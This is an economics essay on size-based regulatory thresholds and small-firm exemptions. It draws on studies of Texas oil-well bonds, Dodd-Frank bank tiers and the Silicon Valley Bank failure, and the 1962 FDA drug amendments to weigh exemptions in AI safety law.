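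Suppose a factory causes $10 of harm per unit without regulation and $6 with it. When regulated, it makes 1,000 units and causes $6,000 of harm. If it cuts output to 500 units to become exempt, total harm falls to $5,000. If it only has to cut output to 800 units, total harm rises to $8,000. The break-even point is 600 units, where the exempt factory also causes $6,000 of harm.

Kaplow also found that expensive compliance is not in itself a reason to exempt more firms. If a firm is undecided between growing and staying exempt, the compliance cost it would save by staying exempt must equal the profit it would lose on extra sales. These amounts cancel out, so the effect on society depends on the change in harm. In some cases it is best to have no exemption, no matter how much compliance costs.

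The same test gives an unfavourable result for the $500 million example. Suppose a developer's potential for harm is proportional to its revenue. Bunching at $500 million instead of growing to $525 million then makes people less safe if the duties would have cut harm per dollar of revenue by more than about 5%. The true result is probably worse, because a developer that holds back sales still has the same model.

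The problem extends beyond exemptions for small firms. Ito and Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, studied rules that base a firm's obligations on a characteristic the regulator isn't trying to control. Their example is Japanese fuel-economy standards, which give heavier cars easier targets. A carmaker just short of the next weight class can add weight instead of making a more efficient engine. They found that carmakers did make cars heavier in response.

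In an earlier draft, Ito and Sallee estimated that 10% of Japanese vehicles bunched at the weight thresholds. Heavier vehicles impose costs on other people, so the standards worsened that problem while trying to solve another. Ito and Sallee estimated the loss at $1,525 for each car whose weight changed, or $686 million a year in total, which implies about 450,000 altered cars.

A revenue threshold for AI safety obligations has the same weakness. A developer could stay below it by charging less for a model or giving it away for a while, and more people might then use the model. Training compute is closer to what regulators care about. A developer that trains a smaller model to avoid the 10^26 threshold gives up some capability and presumably reduces the danger, unless it can get the same capability with less compute.

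### Firms that can't pay for the harm they cause

Supporters of an exemption might reply that small firms still have to pay damages if something goes wrong, so they have good reason to be careful. The economist Steven Shavell identified the flaw in this argument in a 1986 article on what he called the judgment-proof problem. A firm can't lose more than it has. If it has assets of A and may cause a loss of H with probability p, the most it can expect to pay is

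p × A

when A is smaller than H. The rest of the loss falls on the victims or the public.

In the earlier example, a $1 million duty cuts the annual chance of a $1 billion loss by one in a thousand. A firm with $1 billion in assets would save $1 million in expected damages by complying, so it might do so without any law. A firm with $20 million in assets would save only $20,000. Complying voluntarily would be irrational for the smaller firm, even though it would benefit everyone else just as much.

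A standard argument for regulating firms instead of relying on lawsuits is that some firms couldn't pay for all the harm they might cause. Kaplow notes the irony that the firms this applies to most are often the exempt ones. These firms also get an unfair advantage, because their costs don't include the full risk of what they do.

In AI, the judgment-proof problem is worst among small firms but not limited to them, because the damage from a large enough catastrophe would exceed any company's assets. A laboratory with little cash but a high valuation may still be quite cautious, because its owners could also lose the firm's future prospects.

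### What happened when Texas drillers had to post bonds

Oil and gas production is a good test of the theory. When a well is exhausted, its operator has to plug it with cement to stop it from contaminating groundwater or leaking methane. An operator that goes bankrupt can leave the well as an "orphan" for the state to plug. In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every operator to post a bond, a guarantee from an insurer or other backer to pay for cleanup if the operator doesn't. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that insurers set premiums according to each driller's safety record and ability to cover environmental costs.

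In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) measured the effects of Texas's bond requirement by comparing firms that already had bonds with similar firms that would need them a few months later. Starting in March 2002, each operator had to post its bond when it renewed its annual licence. The state had already assigned the renewal months, and operators couldn't change them.

Many of the smallest firms left the industry. Boomhower divided operators into five equal groups by size, and firms in the smallest fifth earned less than about $27,000 a year. In the year the requirement took effect, 28% of that group left, up from 16.5% the year before. Among the largest fifth, the exit rate rose only from 7.0% to 7.1%. The smaller firms that stayed cut their output by about 5% when they became bonded, and Boomhower found no such drop at licence renewals in other years.

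Larger firms with better environmental records took over most of the production. Transfers rose most sharply for the best sites. The smallest three-fifths of operators transferred 12.8% of their high-quality leases that year, compared with 3.9% in the surrounding years. Across all their leases, the share was 15.6%, compared with 9.0%. The production that stopped was expensive, and its cost to society may have exceeded its value.

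Environmental harm fell on all three of Boomhower's measures:

| Outcome | Change after the law |
|---|---|
| Orphan wells per lease, among firms leaving the industry | −65% |
| Violations of water-protection rules per lease | −25% |
| Blowouts (uncontrolled releases from a well) per active drilling rig | −69%, or −51% when compared with Louisiana |

The first two results are the more convincing. Small firms orphaned far fewer wells, and their violations fell while those of large firms hardly changed, as the theory predicts. Boomhower couldn't reliably match the blowout records to individual operators, so those figures cover the whole state and we can't tell whether small firms caused the improvement. But the comparison with Louisiana, which had no such law, makes it less likely that a national trend caused all of the improvement.

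Each orphan well that the law prevented saved perhaps $120,000, mostly by protecting groundwater. Boomhower warned that this figure depends on many strong assumptions.

The bonds had this effect even though they were small. In testimony to the Texas legislature, the Sierra Club, an environmental group, said that an operator could cover a 1,000-foot well with a $2,000 bond, while plugging a well cost about $23,000 on average. Perhaps the need to find a willing insurer mattered more than the size of the bond.

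The law didn't solve the problem permanently. Texas still had nearly 8,900 orphan wells in May 2025, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas oil companies face new deadlines to plug inactive wells* (2025). A newer law, enforced from September 2027, will require operators to plug wells inactive for at least 15 years.

Large firms can also pass liabilities to small ones. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) studied sales of oil and gas wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas, and found that wells with low revenue were especially likely to go to smaller companies. Five years after a sale, an idle well was 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged than one that had stayed with its owner, according to the NBER's summary of the results, *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). For wells that went from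 large firms to small ones, the gap was about 9 points.

Some of these sales may be sensible, since a small firm with low overheads can keep a weak well running for longer. But the pattern means that an exemption for small firms also affects large companies, which may be able to move their riskiest activities to exempt firms.

Regulators can find it hard to act against a firm with no money. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Too Liable To Regulate* (2026) describes officials who decline to enforce clean-up laws against financially weak coal and gas companies, apparently because a penalty could bankrupt the company and leave taxpayers to clean up its abandoned mines and wells. A fine would be similarly ineffective against an AI laboratory that is almost out of cash. Duties that apply before harm occurs, such as testing and securing a model, depend less on what the firm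 can pay afterwards.

### Is losing small firms always a cost?

The drillers' exit in Texas probably wasn't a loss overall, because many of them could compete only while somebody else would pay for their accidents. Kaplow's model leads to the same conclusion for any firm that barely covers its costs. Its owners lose almost nothing when it closes, and its neighbours no longer suffer the harm it caused.

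Suppose a small AI developer's products are worth $300,000 a year more than they cost to provide, and it closes because it can't afford the $1 million duty. Society loses $300,000 a year, not the $1 million that compliance would have cost. If complying would have reduced the risk by one in a thousand, closing reduces it by at least that much, because the developer no longer poses any risk. That reduction is worth at least $1 million, more than three times what society loses.

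This reasoning leaves out competition, because Kaplow assumed that prices stay the same. That assumption is reasonable for Texas oil, where large and small producers sell the same product and the loss of a few hundred tiny operators doesn't affect the world price. AI has far fewer developers, and their products differ. In the entry model with nine identical firms, the loss of one raises the profit margin on each sale by 11%, which customers pay for through higher prices. They may also lose a product that no other firm would have made.

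The Texas law also differed from most AI safety duties in which firms it drove out. Because premiums reflected each driller's record, a careful small operator could get a bond for less than a reckless one, and the operators that left were those with the worst records. A fixed compliance cost burdens careful and careless laboratories of the same size equally. Under SB 53, the careless laboratory may even pay less, because weaker safety commitments cost less to meet.

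## Evidence from banking

American regulators sort banks into tiers by total assets. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added duties for banks above $10 billion, and more for banks above $50 billion. A 2018 law, and the rules that followed it in 2019, removed many of those duties. Researchers can therefore see how banks behaved when a threshold appeared and when it was removed.

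Dodd-Frank required banks with more than $10 billion in assets to take a yearly stress test, which calculates whether a bank would survive a severe recession. These banks also had to report to a new consumer-protection agency and have a risk committee with independent directors, and the law capped the fees they could charge shops for debit-card payments. Banks with more than $50 billion in assets also needed more capital (shareholders' money that absorbs losses), more assets that they could quickly turn into cash, and a plan for their own orderly closure.

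### What small banks report spending

The simplest way to measure the burden of compliance is to ask banks what they spend on it. *Scale Matters* (2016), from the St. Louis Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, used a survey of 469 banks' compliance spending in 2014. Banks with less than $100 million in assets spent an average of $163,800, or 8.7% of their non-interest expenses. Banks with $1 billion to $10 billion in assets averaged $1.8 million, or 2.9%.

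These figures imply that the larger banks had about 33 times the running costs of the smaller ones but only 11 times the compliance costs, so part of the cost of compliance is fixed. A fixed cost of about $113,000 plus 2.7% of running costs would fit both averages. In that case, the fixed part makes up two-thirds of what the smaller banks spend on compliance and about 6% of what the larger ones spend.

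The St. Louis economists found no sign that the larger banks spent less because they complied less well. In the confidential ratings that supervisors give to each bank's management, top ratings were, if anything, more common among the larger banks. But the economists warned that small banks may exaggerate their costs, and that the banks that answered may not be typical.

The gap persists in later surveys. Siems (2025), in *Do Banking Regulations Disproportionately Impact Smaller Community Banks?*, analysed an annual survey by the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, an association of state regulators. Each year from 2015 to 2024, between 370 and 606 banks estimated what share of each type of expense went on compliance. The table gives the lowest and highest yearly averages.

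| Type of expense | Smallest quarter of banks | Largest quarter of banks |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel | 11.0–15.5% | 5.6–9.6% |
| Data processing | 16.5–22.4% | 10.1–14.0% |
| Legal | 16.8–31.1% | 13.7–20.8% |
| Accounting and auditing | 41.2–49.9% | 25.7–39.9% |
| Consulting | 49.2–63.7% | 18.8–30.3% |

The difference in legal expenses was statistically significant only in 2017. The widest gap is in consulting. This is a small item in a bank's budget, but Trebbi and colleagues' payroll data don't include it.

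Even the banks in the "largest quarter" are fairly small. The cutoff for that group was $441 million in assets in 2015 and $922 million in 2024, so the survey can't show how small banks compare with giant ones. *Too Small to Scale*, Siems and Ross's summary of the results, acknowledges that one banker may count as "compliance" what another counts as "operations", and that the data don't prove that compliance costs make banks less profitable.

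Trebbi and colleagues found the opposite pattern across the economy, with the lightest burden at the smallest firms. The results may differ because a tiny bank still takes deposits and so has to follow much of the banking rulebook, while a tiny firm in another industry is often exempt. They may also differ because Trebbi and colleagues measured the work employees do, while the bank surveys rely on what managers say about it.

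### Working out the cost from bunching

Banks that want lighter rules have a motive to overstate what the rules cost. In *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2022) inferred the cost from how much business the banks gave up to avoid the rules.

They start with the sizes that banks would choose if there were no threshold. Before Dodd-Frank, the number of banks fell smoothly as size increased, close to a power law. Afterwards, banks clustered below each threshold. For every 100 observations of banks with $9 billion to $10 billion, there were 109 of banks with $10 billion to $11 billion before the law and 42 after it. No such change appeared at $20 billion or $40 billion, so banks weren't just aiming for round numbers.

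The next step is to find the marginal bank, which is indifferent between shrinking to the threshold and staying at its preferred size. Only banks that would otherwise be slightly above the threshold shrink, and the wider the range of sizes they shrink from, the more expensive the duties must be.

Deposits and asset values move from day to day, so real banks don't sit exactly at the threshold. Alvero and colleagues therefore add random error to each bank's size, then search for the combination of power law, error and regulatory cost that makes the observed sizes most likely. For the $10 billion threshold, the best fit puts the marginal bank at $10.97 billion.

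The last step converts that size into a cost. If T is the threshold, S is the size that the marginal bank would prefer and τ is the cost as a share of its profits, then

τ ≈ 1 − (T/S) × [1 + ln(S/T)]

With a threshold T of $10 billion and a preferred size S of $10.97 billion for the marginal bank, the regulatory cost τ is about 0.41% of profits. At the $50 billion threshold, the marginal bank would prefer $52.4 billion, which adds a further 0.11%. A bank with $50 billion in assets and average profits of 1.6% of assets would pay both, or about $4.2 million a year, roughly the cost of 52 compliance officers.

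A bank would give up 9% of its assets to avoid a cost of 0.41% of its profits because the last dollars it takes in add almost nothing to profit. A bank attracts more deposits by paying more for them, and it keeps growing until another dollar would add nothing.

The estimate depends heavily on this assumption. In the previous section's $500 million example, every dollar of revenue brought in the same profit. If the same were true of bank assets, giving up 9% of them would mean giving up 9% of profits, and the same bunching would imply a cost about 20 times as high. The assumption is reasonable for an established bank that can choose its size, but it would be a poor one for a young AI company that is still far from the size it wants to reach.

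### Why the estimates disagree

Banks' own estimates of what Dodd-Frank cost them are much higher. Alvero and colleagues converted several of these estimates into shares of profit. The estimate from a survey of ten banks by the magazine Bank Director came to 9.9% of profit, while figures from JPMorgan and Citigroup, two of the largest American banks, came to 0.9%.

Exaggeration may explain part of the gap, but the methods also measure different things. Bunching captures only the extra cost of crossing a threshold. A rule that applies to every bank gives none of them a reason to stay small, so even a large cost would not show up in the size distribution. The St. Louis and bunching figures could both be right if paperwork is a heavy burden for a bank with $80 million in assets, while moving into the next regulatory tier adds little cost for a bank with $10 billion.

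Banks that cross a threshold face indirect costs as well as compliance spending. The cap on debit-card fees reduces their income, and a capital requirement changes how they fund themselves. Alvero and colleagues also compared the accounts of banks above and below $10 billion and found almost no increase in legal, staffing or other administrative expenses. They think this comparison understates the burden because it misses these indirect costs and because some banks avoided the duties by shrinking.

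The survey evidence gives the entrenchment argument stronger support because it concerns duties that the smallest firms can't escape. But the bunching evidence comes from rules more like the AI laws described earlier, which impose most of their costs when a company crosses a threshold.

### How the largest banks can gain from rules aimed at them

Alvero and colleagues also simulated the banking market with and without the Dodd-Frank costs. Banks with more than $50 billion in assets, which had the heaviest duties, lost about 1.3% of their profits, but their share of all bank assets rose.

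This happens for two reasons. First, some medium-sized banks, which are among the largest banks' nearest rivals, shrink to stay below a threshold. Most of the largest banks keep their size because they are so far above the threshold that shrinking wouldn't pay. Second, fewer people start banks. Part of a new bank's value is the chance that it will one day be large, and future regulation makes that chance worth less. In the simulation, the number of banks falls by 0.18%, even though new banks are exempt and those that open earn slightly more than before.

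The same could happen in AI. An investor in a start-up with revenue far below $500 million still cares about what happens above that level, because most of the return would come from the company growing past it.

But the effect in the simulation is tiny. The largest banks' share of assets rises from 86.96% to 86.98%. Their actual share rose from 79.1% before Dodd-Frank to 82.9% afterwards, an increase nearly 200 times as large. The simulation supports the claim that tiered rules can entrench large firms, but it suggests that something else caused nearly all of the change in American banking.

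Mergers are one possible explanation, and the simulation leaves them out. Marsh and Jacobs (2026), in *What Explains Bank Asset Growth Since the Global Financial Crisis?*, followed banks that had less than $10 billion in assets in 2010. By the end of 2024, 61 of them had crossed that threshold, and 57 of those were still below $50 billion. The typical bank among the 57 grew by 9.9% a year, or 4.6% without acquisitions. Banks that stayed below $10 billion grew by 4.9% a year, or 4.3% without acquisitions. Acquisitions therefore account for almost all of the difference in growth between the two groups.

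Marsh and Jacobs suggest that banks near the threshold either limit their growth to stay below it or grow well past it to spread the new fixed costs over a larger business. If so, a threshold can cause consolidation as well as bunching. Their figures are weak evidence of this, though, because a bank that buys others is more likely to cross any size threshold, whether or not it triggers regulatory duties.

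### Why so few new banks open

From 1960 to 2006, an average of 185 new banks opened in the United States each year. From 2010 to 2024, the average was below seven. Because the drop in openings came soon after the financial crisis and Dodd-Frank, many bankers blamed the new rules.

Adams and Gramlich (2014) tested this in *Where Are All the New Banks?* with a model of decisions to open banks between 1976 and 2013. They found that at least 75% of the fall in new banks would have happened without any change in regulation, because a weak economy and low interest rates had made banking less profitable. They found the effect of regulation alone harder to quantify.

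If the economy and interest rates were the main cause, new banks should have returned when conditions improved. But only nine opened in 2023, even though the economy had grown and the central bank had raised its main interest rate above 5% by July. This could mean that regulation mattered more than Adams and Gramlich thought, or that another obstacle had replaced low interest rates.

In *Determinants of De Novo Bank Formation*, a Kansas City Fed study, Jones, Myers and Wilkinson (2026) favour the second explanation. They used data from 1960 to 2023 to relate the number of new banks to economic conditions, regulation, population changes and technology. Technology, which they measured by private investment in computers and software, had the largest effect. Online banking lets an established bank serve a distant town without opening a branch there, so a new local bank no longer has an unserved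 market in that town.

Regulation had a smaller but real effect. Jones and colleagues estimated how many more banks would open each year if the volume of federal rules and the capital that new banks start with both fell by a typical amount (one standard deviation). They give 13 in the main text but five or six in the conclusion. The higher figure fits their separate estimates for the two changes, but both figures are far too small to bring back 185 new banks a year.

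These results are less secure than they look. Jones and colleagues had only 64 yearly observations. Spending on technology rose for most of the period, but so did many other things that might discourage new banks. They measured regulation by the number of pages in the Federal Register, which covers every industry. The estimated effect of regulation grew when they added a measure of internet use and shrank when they used digital banking as the measure of technology.

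The number of commercial banks fell 27%, from 5,338 in 2015 to 3,914 in 2024, according to Siems. This decline has a lot to do with the shortage of new banks. Mergers contributed too, but Marsh and Jacobs report that they slowed from about 440 in 2000 to about 200 a year from 2012 to 2020. At the old rate of 185 new banks a year, newcomers would have replaced most of the banks that disappeared in the later period.

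Siems and Ross consider regulation a significant contributor to the decline in the number of banks, though not the only one. The timing provides limited support for this view. The number fell by about 4% a year between 2015 and 2018, and by about 3% a year in the six years after Congress relaxed the rules. The looser rules could explain the slowdown, but the pandemic and higher interest rates also discouraged mergers.

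### Relaxing the tiers in 2018 and 2019

The relief offers a more direct test of what an exemption does. The 2018 law ended or reduced several of the duties at $10 billion and $50 billion. The rules of 2019 then replaced the single tier for large banks with several:

| Total assets | Main duties before | Main duties from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion to $100 billion | Extra capital and liquidity requirements, yearly stress tests | No large-bank tier |
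| $100 billion to $250 billion | Same | Regulators' stress test every two years, some liquidity requirements |
| $250 billion to $700 billion | Same | Regulators' stress test every year, tighter liquidity requirements |
| Above $700 billion | Same | Yearly tests by both regulators and the bank, strictest liquidity requirements |

A separate category covers the few American banks that regulators consider important to the global financial system. A bank's tier can also depend on features such as its short-term borrowing and international activity, but total assets determine the tier for most banks.

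Banks responded quickly to the 2018 law. Alvero and colleagues repeated their estimate for the six quarters after it and found that the cost of crossing $10 billion had fallen by about half, to 0.22% of profits, while the cost of crossing $50 billion had fallen almost to zero.

Siedlarek and Wang (2026) extended the analysis to 2023 for the Cleveland Fed in *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks under the 2019 Tailoring Framework*. Bunching below $50 billion declined, and banks crossed that line about twice as often as before. New bunching appeared below $100 billion, with many banks at around $90 billion, and to a lesser extent below $250 billion. The stronger bunching below $100 billion makes sense because crossing that line brings entirely new duties, while crossing $250 billion mostly tightens existing ones.

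The new thresholds didn't stop banks from growing. Five banks rose above $100 billion after the change, compared with four before it, and four rose above $250 billion, compared with two. These numbers are too small to conclude much from. Inflation and pandemic relief payments also increased bank deposits in these years, which probably accounts for some of the extra crossings at $50 billion too.

Removing a threshold therefore seems to have freed some medium-sized banks to grow, as the entrenchment argument predicts. It also meant that regulators watched those banks less closely as they grew.

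### The failure of Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and their investors. As investors put more money into start-ups, the assets of SVB's parent company grew from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion at the end of 2021. The bank put much of the new money into long-term government-backed bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022.

On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and had asked for another $100 billion by the following morning, when California regulators closed the bank. About 94% of its deposits were above the limit for deposit insurance, so most customers had good reason to withdraw their money. The government then protected all of them to keep the panic from spreading. The Federal Deposit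 Insurance Corporation (FDIC) initially estimated the cost to its insurance fund at about $20 billion.

In 2015 SVB's chief executive, Greg Becker, asked Congress to raise the $50 billion threshold, arguing that banks like his didn't threaten the financial system. When SVB failed, it was in the lowest large-bank tier under the 2019 rules.

Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led its own review of why Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed. The review, published in April 2023, blamed the bank's managers first, but it also blamed supervisors for being slow to see how serious the problems were and to make the bank fix them. SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks.

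Under the earlier, stricter rules, SVB would have had to meet a full liquidity requirement, and the review estimated that it would have been about 9% short in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023. The lighter rules also gave growing banks time to adjust, so SVB would not have had its first stress test by regulators until 2024, about three years after it passed $100 billion in assets. The review also described a change of culture, in which supervisors felt they needed more evidence before acting against a bank.

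Defenders of the 2019 rules replied that the old ones would not have saved SVB. Randal Quarles, who had overseen the changes as Barr's predecessor, denied that they had contributed to the failure. The regulators' stress tests at the time assumed a recession with falling interest rates, but rising rates ruined SVB. Under the older capital rules, SVB would have had to count about $1.9 billion of its bond losses against its capital, but not the roughly $15 billion of losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, which even the largest banks did not have to count.

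Supervisors had already found many of SVB's problems and had the power to act on them without stricter rules. Congress had let the Federal Reserve keep tougher standards for banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets, so the Fed chose to grant much of the relief SVB received.

The replies are convincing about stress tests and less so about liquidity. The liquid assets required under a full liquidity rule would probably not have covered a run in which a quarter of deposits left in a day. But a shortfall against that rule in December would have given managers and supervisors a clear breach to deal with three months before the run. The review claimed only that stricter requirements would probably have made the bank more resilient, not that they would have prevented its failure.

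The case also shows two weaknesses of size thresholds. SVB was fragile because it relied on uninsured deposits from a small group of customers who talked to each other, and its total assets reflected little of that risk. The duties also took effect too slowly for a bank that tripled in size in two years. SB 53's revenue test has a similar delay because it uses revenue from the previous calendar year.

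The lost protection may have been cheap. In a rough calculation, the duties of the old $50 billion tier would have cost a bank of SVB's size about $3.7 million a year, or 0.11% of profits. By the rule in the previous section, they would have been worth imposing if they cut the yearly chance of a $20 billion loss by about one in 5,400. The 0.11% figure comes from banks near $50 billion, and stricter liquidity rules could cost a larger bank much more. But even at ten times the cost, a cut of about one in 540 would have justified the duties.

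### The debate over raising the thresholds

Dodd-Frank's $10 billion threshold has stayed the same since 2010, while prices and real economic output have each risen by about 40%. If the threshold had risen with prices, it would now be about $14 billion, and if it had risen with nominal GDP, it would be nearly $20 billion. A bank can therefore move into a higher tier without growing relative to the economy.

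Representative Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican not related to the vice chair, introduced the Tailoring and Indexing Enhanced Regulations (TIER) Act in December 2025 to change this. According to PolicySoup's summary, *TIER Act of 2025*, the bill would raise the thresholds from $10 billion to $15 billion, $50 billion to $75 billion, $100 billion to $150 billion and $250 billion to $370 billion. Regulators would then adjust them every five years in line with GDP. The House Financial Services Committee voted for the bill the same month, as ABA Banking Journal's *House committee advances ABA-backed bills* (2025) reports, and sent an amended version to the full House in February 2026.

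The case for the bill comes largely from the banks. Mondres (2026) writes for the American Bankers Association in *End the static around bank asset thresholds* that fixed thresholds discourage lending and spread supervisors too thinly over banks that pose little risk. Mondres also cites Federal Reserve governor Christopher Waller, who argues that a bank's importance to the financial system depends on its size relative to the economy.

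Waller's argument supports indexing a threshold to GDP when the threshold is meant to identify banks whose failure would hurt everyone else. The argument is weaker when the threshold is meant to spare small banks a fixed cost. The right level then depends on the cost of compliance, which rises with wages and prices but need not rise just because the country has more people or businesses.

The increases also differ in how far they exceed inflation. Raising the $10 billion threshold to $15 billion does little more than make up for inflation since 2010. The $250 billion threshold for large banks was set in 2018, and raising it by nearly half goes well beyond inflation since then. A bank the size of SVB would still be above the proposed $150 billion threshold, but Signature Bank, which had about $110 billion in assets and failed two days after SVB, would have been below it.

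Bunching may have a benefit. Marsh and Jacobs cite Morgan and Yang (2016), who noted that thresholds could limit how many banks grow so large that the government has to rescue them. Higher thresholds would weaken that restraint.

Much of the idea may become policy even if the TIER Act doesn't pass. The FDIC began indexing some of its thresholds in November 2025. The House has since passed the Main Street Capital Access Act, which would, according to Mondres, create a process for regulators to review and update thresholds without a single formula. *Sen. Britt to introduce GOP-led indexing bill* (Williams, September 2026) reported a similar effort in the Senate. On 1 December, Michelle Bowman, who now heads supervision at the Federal Reserve, testified that the Fed was drafting a plan to adjust its own thresholds every five years, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal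 and GSIB Surcharge Framework*. She said some of those thresholds hadn't changed in four decades.

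## Evidence from pharmaceuticals

American drug regulators require the same kind of evidence from every company, whereas bank regulators require more from larger banks. A start-up with one drug has to show that the drug is safe and that it works, and so does a company with fifty thousand employees. The drug industry is therefore a place to study what happens to small firms when a safety standard is high and their size doesn't exempt them.

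### What the 1962 amendments added

Since 1938, companies have had to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is safe before they sell it. At first, a company could go ahead if the FDA did not object within 60 days. Around 1960, the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Congress responded in 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris amendments.

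The amendments required scientific evidence that a new drug works, and required companies to submit animal results and a plan before testing a drug on people. They also gave the FDA control over advertising claims and ended automatic approval. Approval took an average of about seven months before 1962 and about 27 months from 1967.

Evidence that a drug works usually comes from a clinical trial, which compares patients who take the drug with patients who don't. The number of patients depends on how strong the drug's effect is. For an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each of the two groups needs about

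n ≈ 16 × (σ/δ)²

patients. Here δ is the average improvement from the drug, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much results vary between patients. Suppose blood pressure varies with a standard deviation of 15 points. A drug that lowers it by 5 points needs a trial of about 290 people, and one that lowers it by 2 points needs about 1,800. At $40,000 a patient, the trials would cost about $12 million and $72 million.

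Expected sales don't appear in the formula, so the trial is a fixed compliance cost. The company also has to pay for the trial before the drug earns anything, and most drugs fail. About one in three drugs that entered human trials in the 1950s reached the market, but fewer than one in ten did among those that entered trials soon after 1962. If each drug has a one-in-ten chance and the results are independent, a company with a single drug has a 90% chance of ending up with nothing, compared with 12% for a company with 20 drugs. Small firms therefore face a greater risk of ruin as well as a higher cost for their size.

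### How far the amendments reduced innovation

The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known early estimate in 1973, in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. Peltzman used data from 1948 to 1962 to relate the number of new drugs to measures of demand, such as the number of prescriptions, and then predicted how many new drugs would have appeared after 1962 without the amendments. Far fewer appeared than predicted, and Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall to the law.

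Using this method, Peltzman estimated that the amendments halved the number of new drugs each year and doubled the cost of developing one, according to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a magazine profile of him. Weaker competition cost consumers another $50 million a year in higher prices. Peltzman put the net cost at $300 million to $400 million a year in illness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented.

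The new standard also seemed to keep out few ineffective drugs. Peltzman used assessments by hospitals, state panels and the American Medical Association, and found that both before and after 1962, less than 10% of new drugs were ineffective.

The main weakness of Peltzman's estimate is that it includes the effects of everything else that changed around 1962. After thalidomide, doctors may have become warier of new drugs, and companies may have tested them more carefully even without the law. Scientists may also have made the easier discoveries already. The estimate of lost lives has the same problem because it depends on how many drugs the law kept off the market.

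*Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) compared the United States with the United Kingdom to try to separate these causes. Both countries had strong drug companies, and thalidomide had harmed British children. But until 1971, Britain didn't require formal proof that a drug worked.

They measured research productivity as the number of new chemical entities (drugs whose active ingredient was new to the market) that each country's industry discovered and introduced per dollar of research spending. Productivity fell by a factor of 5.9 in the United States and 2.8 in Britain between 1960–61 and 1966–70. Something other than the amendments was making research less productive in both countries. If it affected both equally, the amendments roughly doubled the research cost of each new American drug, since 5.9 divided by 2.8 is 2.1.

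The full analysis used yearly data and several sets of assumptions. It estimated that regulation caused a 1.8- to 2.3-fold increase in cost, which was more than a third of the total rise.

Some of the errors in this comparison make the estimate too low. Britain introduced its own safety reviews in 1963, and British companies that wanted to sell in America had to meet American rules, but Grabowski and colleagues treated the whole British decline as unrelated to regulation. More seriously, they had only two years of British productivity data from before the amendments. If those years were unusual, the comparison could be wrong in either direction.

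The timing gives some support to their conclusion. American productivity had already fallen by 77% in 1962–66, compared with 43% in Britain. A gradual shortage of good ideas would not explain such a sudden difference between the two countries, though a stronger American reaction to thalidomide might.

### Small firms' losses and large firms' gains

We can't tell from a higher cost per drug which firms suffered. Grabowski and Vernon (1977), in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, counted how many firms introduced new drugs and calculated the largest firms' share of those drugs' sales, counting only each drug's first three years.

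| | 1957–61 | 1962–66 | 1967–71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chemical entities | 233 | 93 | 76 |
| Firms with at least one | 51 | 34 | 23 |
| Four largest firms' share of new-drug sales | 24.0% | 25.0% | 48.7% |
| Four largest firms' share of all drug sales | 26.5% | 24.0% | 26.1% |

The fall from 51 firms to 23 is weaker evidence than it looks. When an industry introduces a third as many drugs, fewer firms will introduce one, even if the law affects all firms equally. The rise in the four largest firms' share of new-drug sales is stronger evidence because their share of all sales hardly changed. But the rise came entirely in the last period, when a few very successful drugs could have had a large effect on the total.

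Grabowski and Vernon suggested that multinational companies coped better because they could test and sell drugs abroad while they waited for FDA approval. Of the American-discovered drugs introduced in Britain in 1960–62, only about a tenth reached patients there before patients in the United States. By 1972–74, about two-thirds did, including some that had not reached the American market.

The most direct study is *Regulation and Firm Size* by Thomas (1990), who had also worked on the 1978 comparison. Thomas grouped American companies by research spending and again used British productivity trends to separate the effect of FDA rules from other causes. Small firms suffered "devastating reductions" in research productivity. The largest firms had only moderate reductions, and the sales they gained from reduced competition more than made up for the loss.

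A made-up example shows how a firm can become less productive and still earn more. Suppose a large firm would have produced ten drugs that earned $100 million each. After the rule it produces nine, but with fewer competing drugs on the market, each earns $120 million. Its income rises from $1 billion to $1.08 billion. A small firm that expected to produce one drug now has a 30% chance of producing one, so its expected income falls from $100 million to $36 million.

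Thomas's finding is stronger evidence of entrenchment than the banking studies provide. The largest drug companies apparently benefited overall from rules that applied to them in full, while the largest banks in Alvero and colleagues' simulation gained a little market share but lost profits. Thomas's finding also fits the entry model, in which a fixed cost that falls on every firm can benefit those that survive.

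Thomas's study still relies on Britain as the comparison. A general shortage of discoveries can't easily explain why small American firms lost so much more than large ones, but new scientific methods that favoured big laboratories could. The study also measures how companies fared, not patients. If small firms had relied more on drugs that couldn't pass an efficacy test, losing some of those drugs would benefit patients.

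### Do large companies have an easier time at the FDA?

Large companies could also have gained if the FDA treated them better. *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004) studied 766 drugs submitted between 1979 and 2000, including some that the FDA had not approved, and found that larger firms got faster approvals.

Carpenter and colleagues tested whether political influence explained larger firms' advantage, using data such as companies' lobbying budgets, and found no consistent evidence that it did. Two other causes explained up to 70% of the advantage. The FDA knew the larger firms better from their past applications, which alone explained 30–55%. It also moved faster on the first drugs for a disease, when patients were pressing hardest for a treatment.

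The same written standard can be easier to meet for a company that regulators already know. Regulators know less about how a newcomer works, so they take longer to become confident in its results. The delay hurts a small firm more if it has no other product to sell in the meantime.

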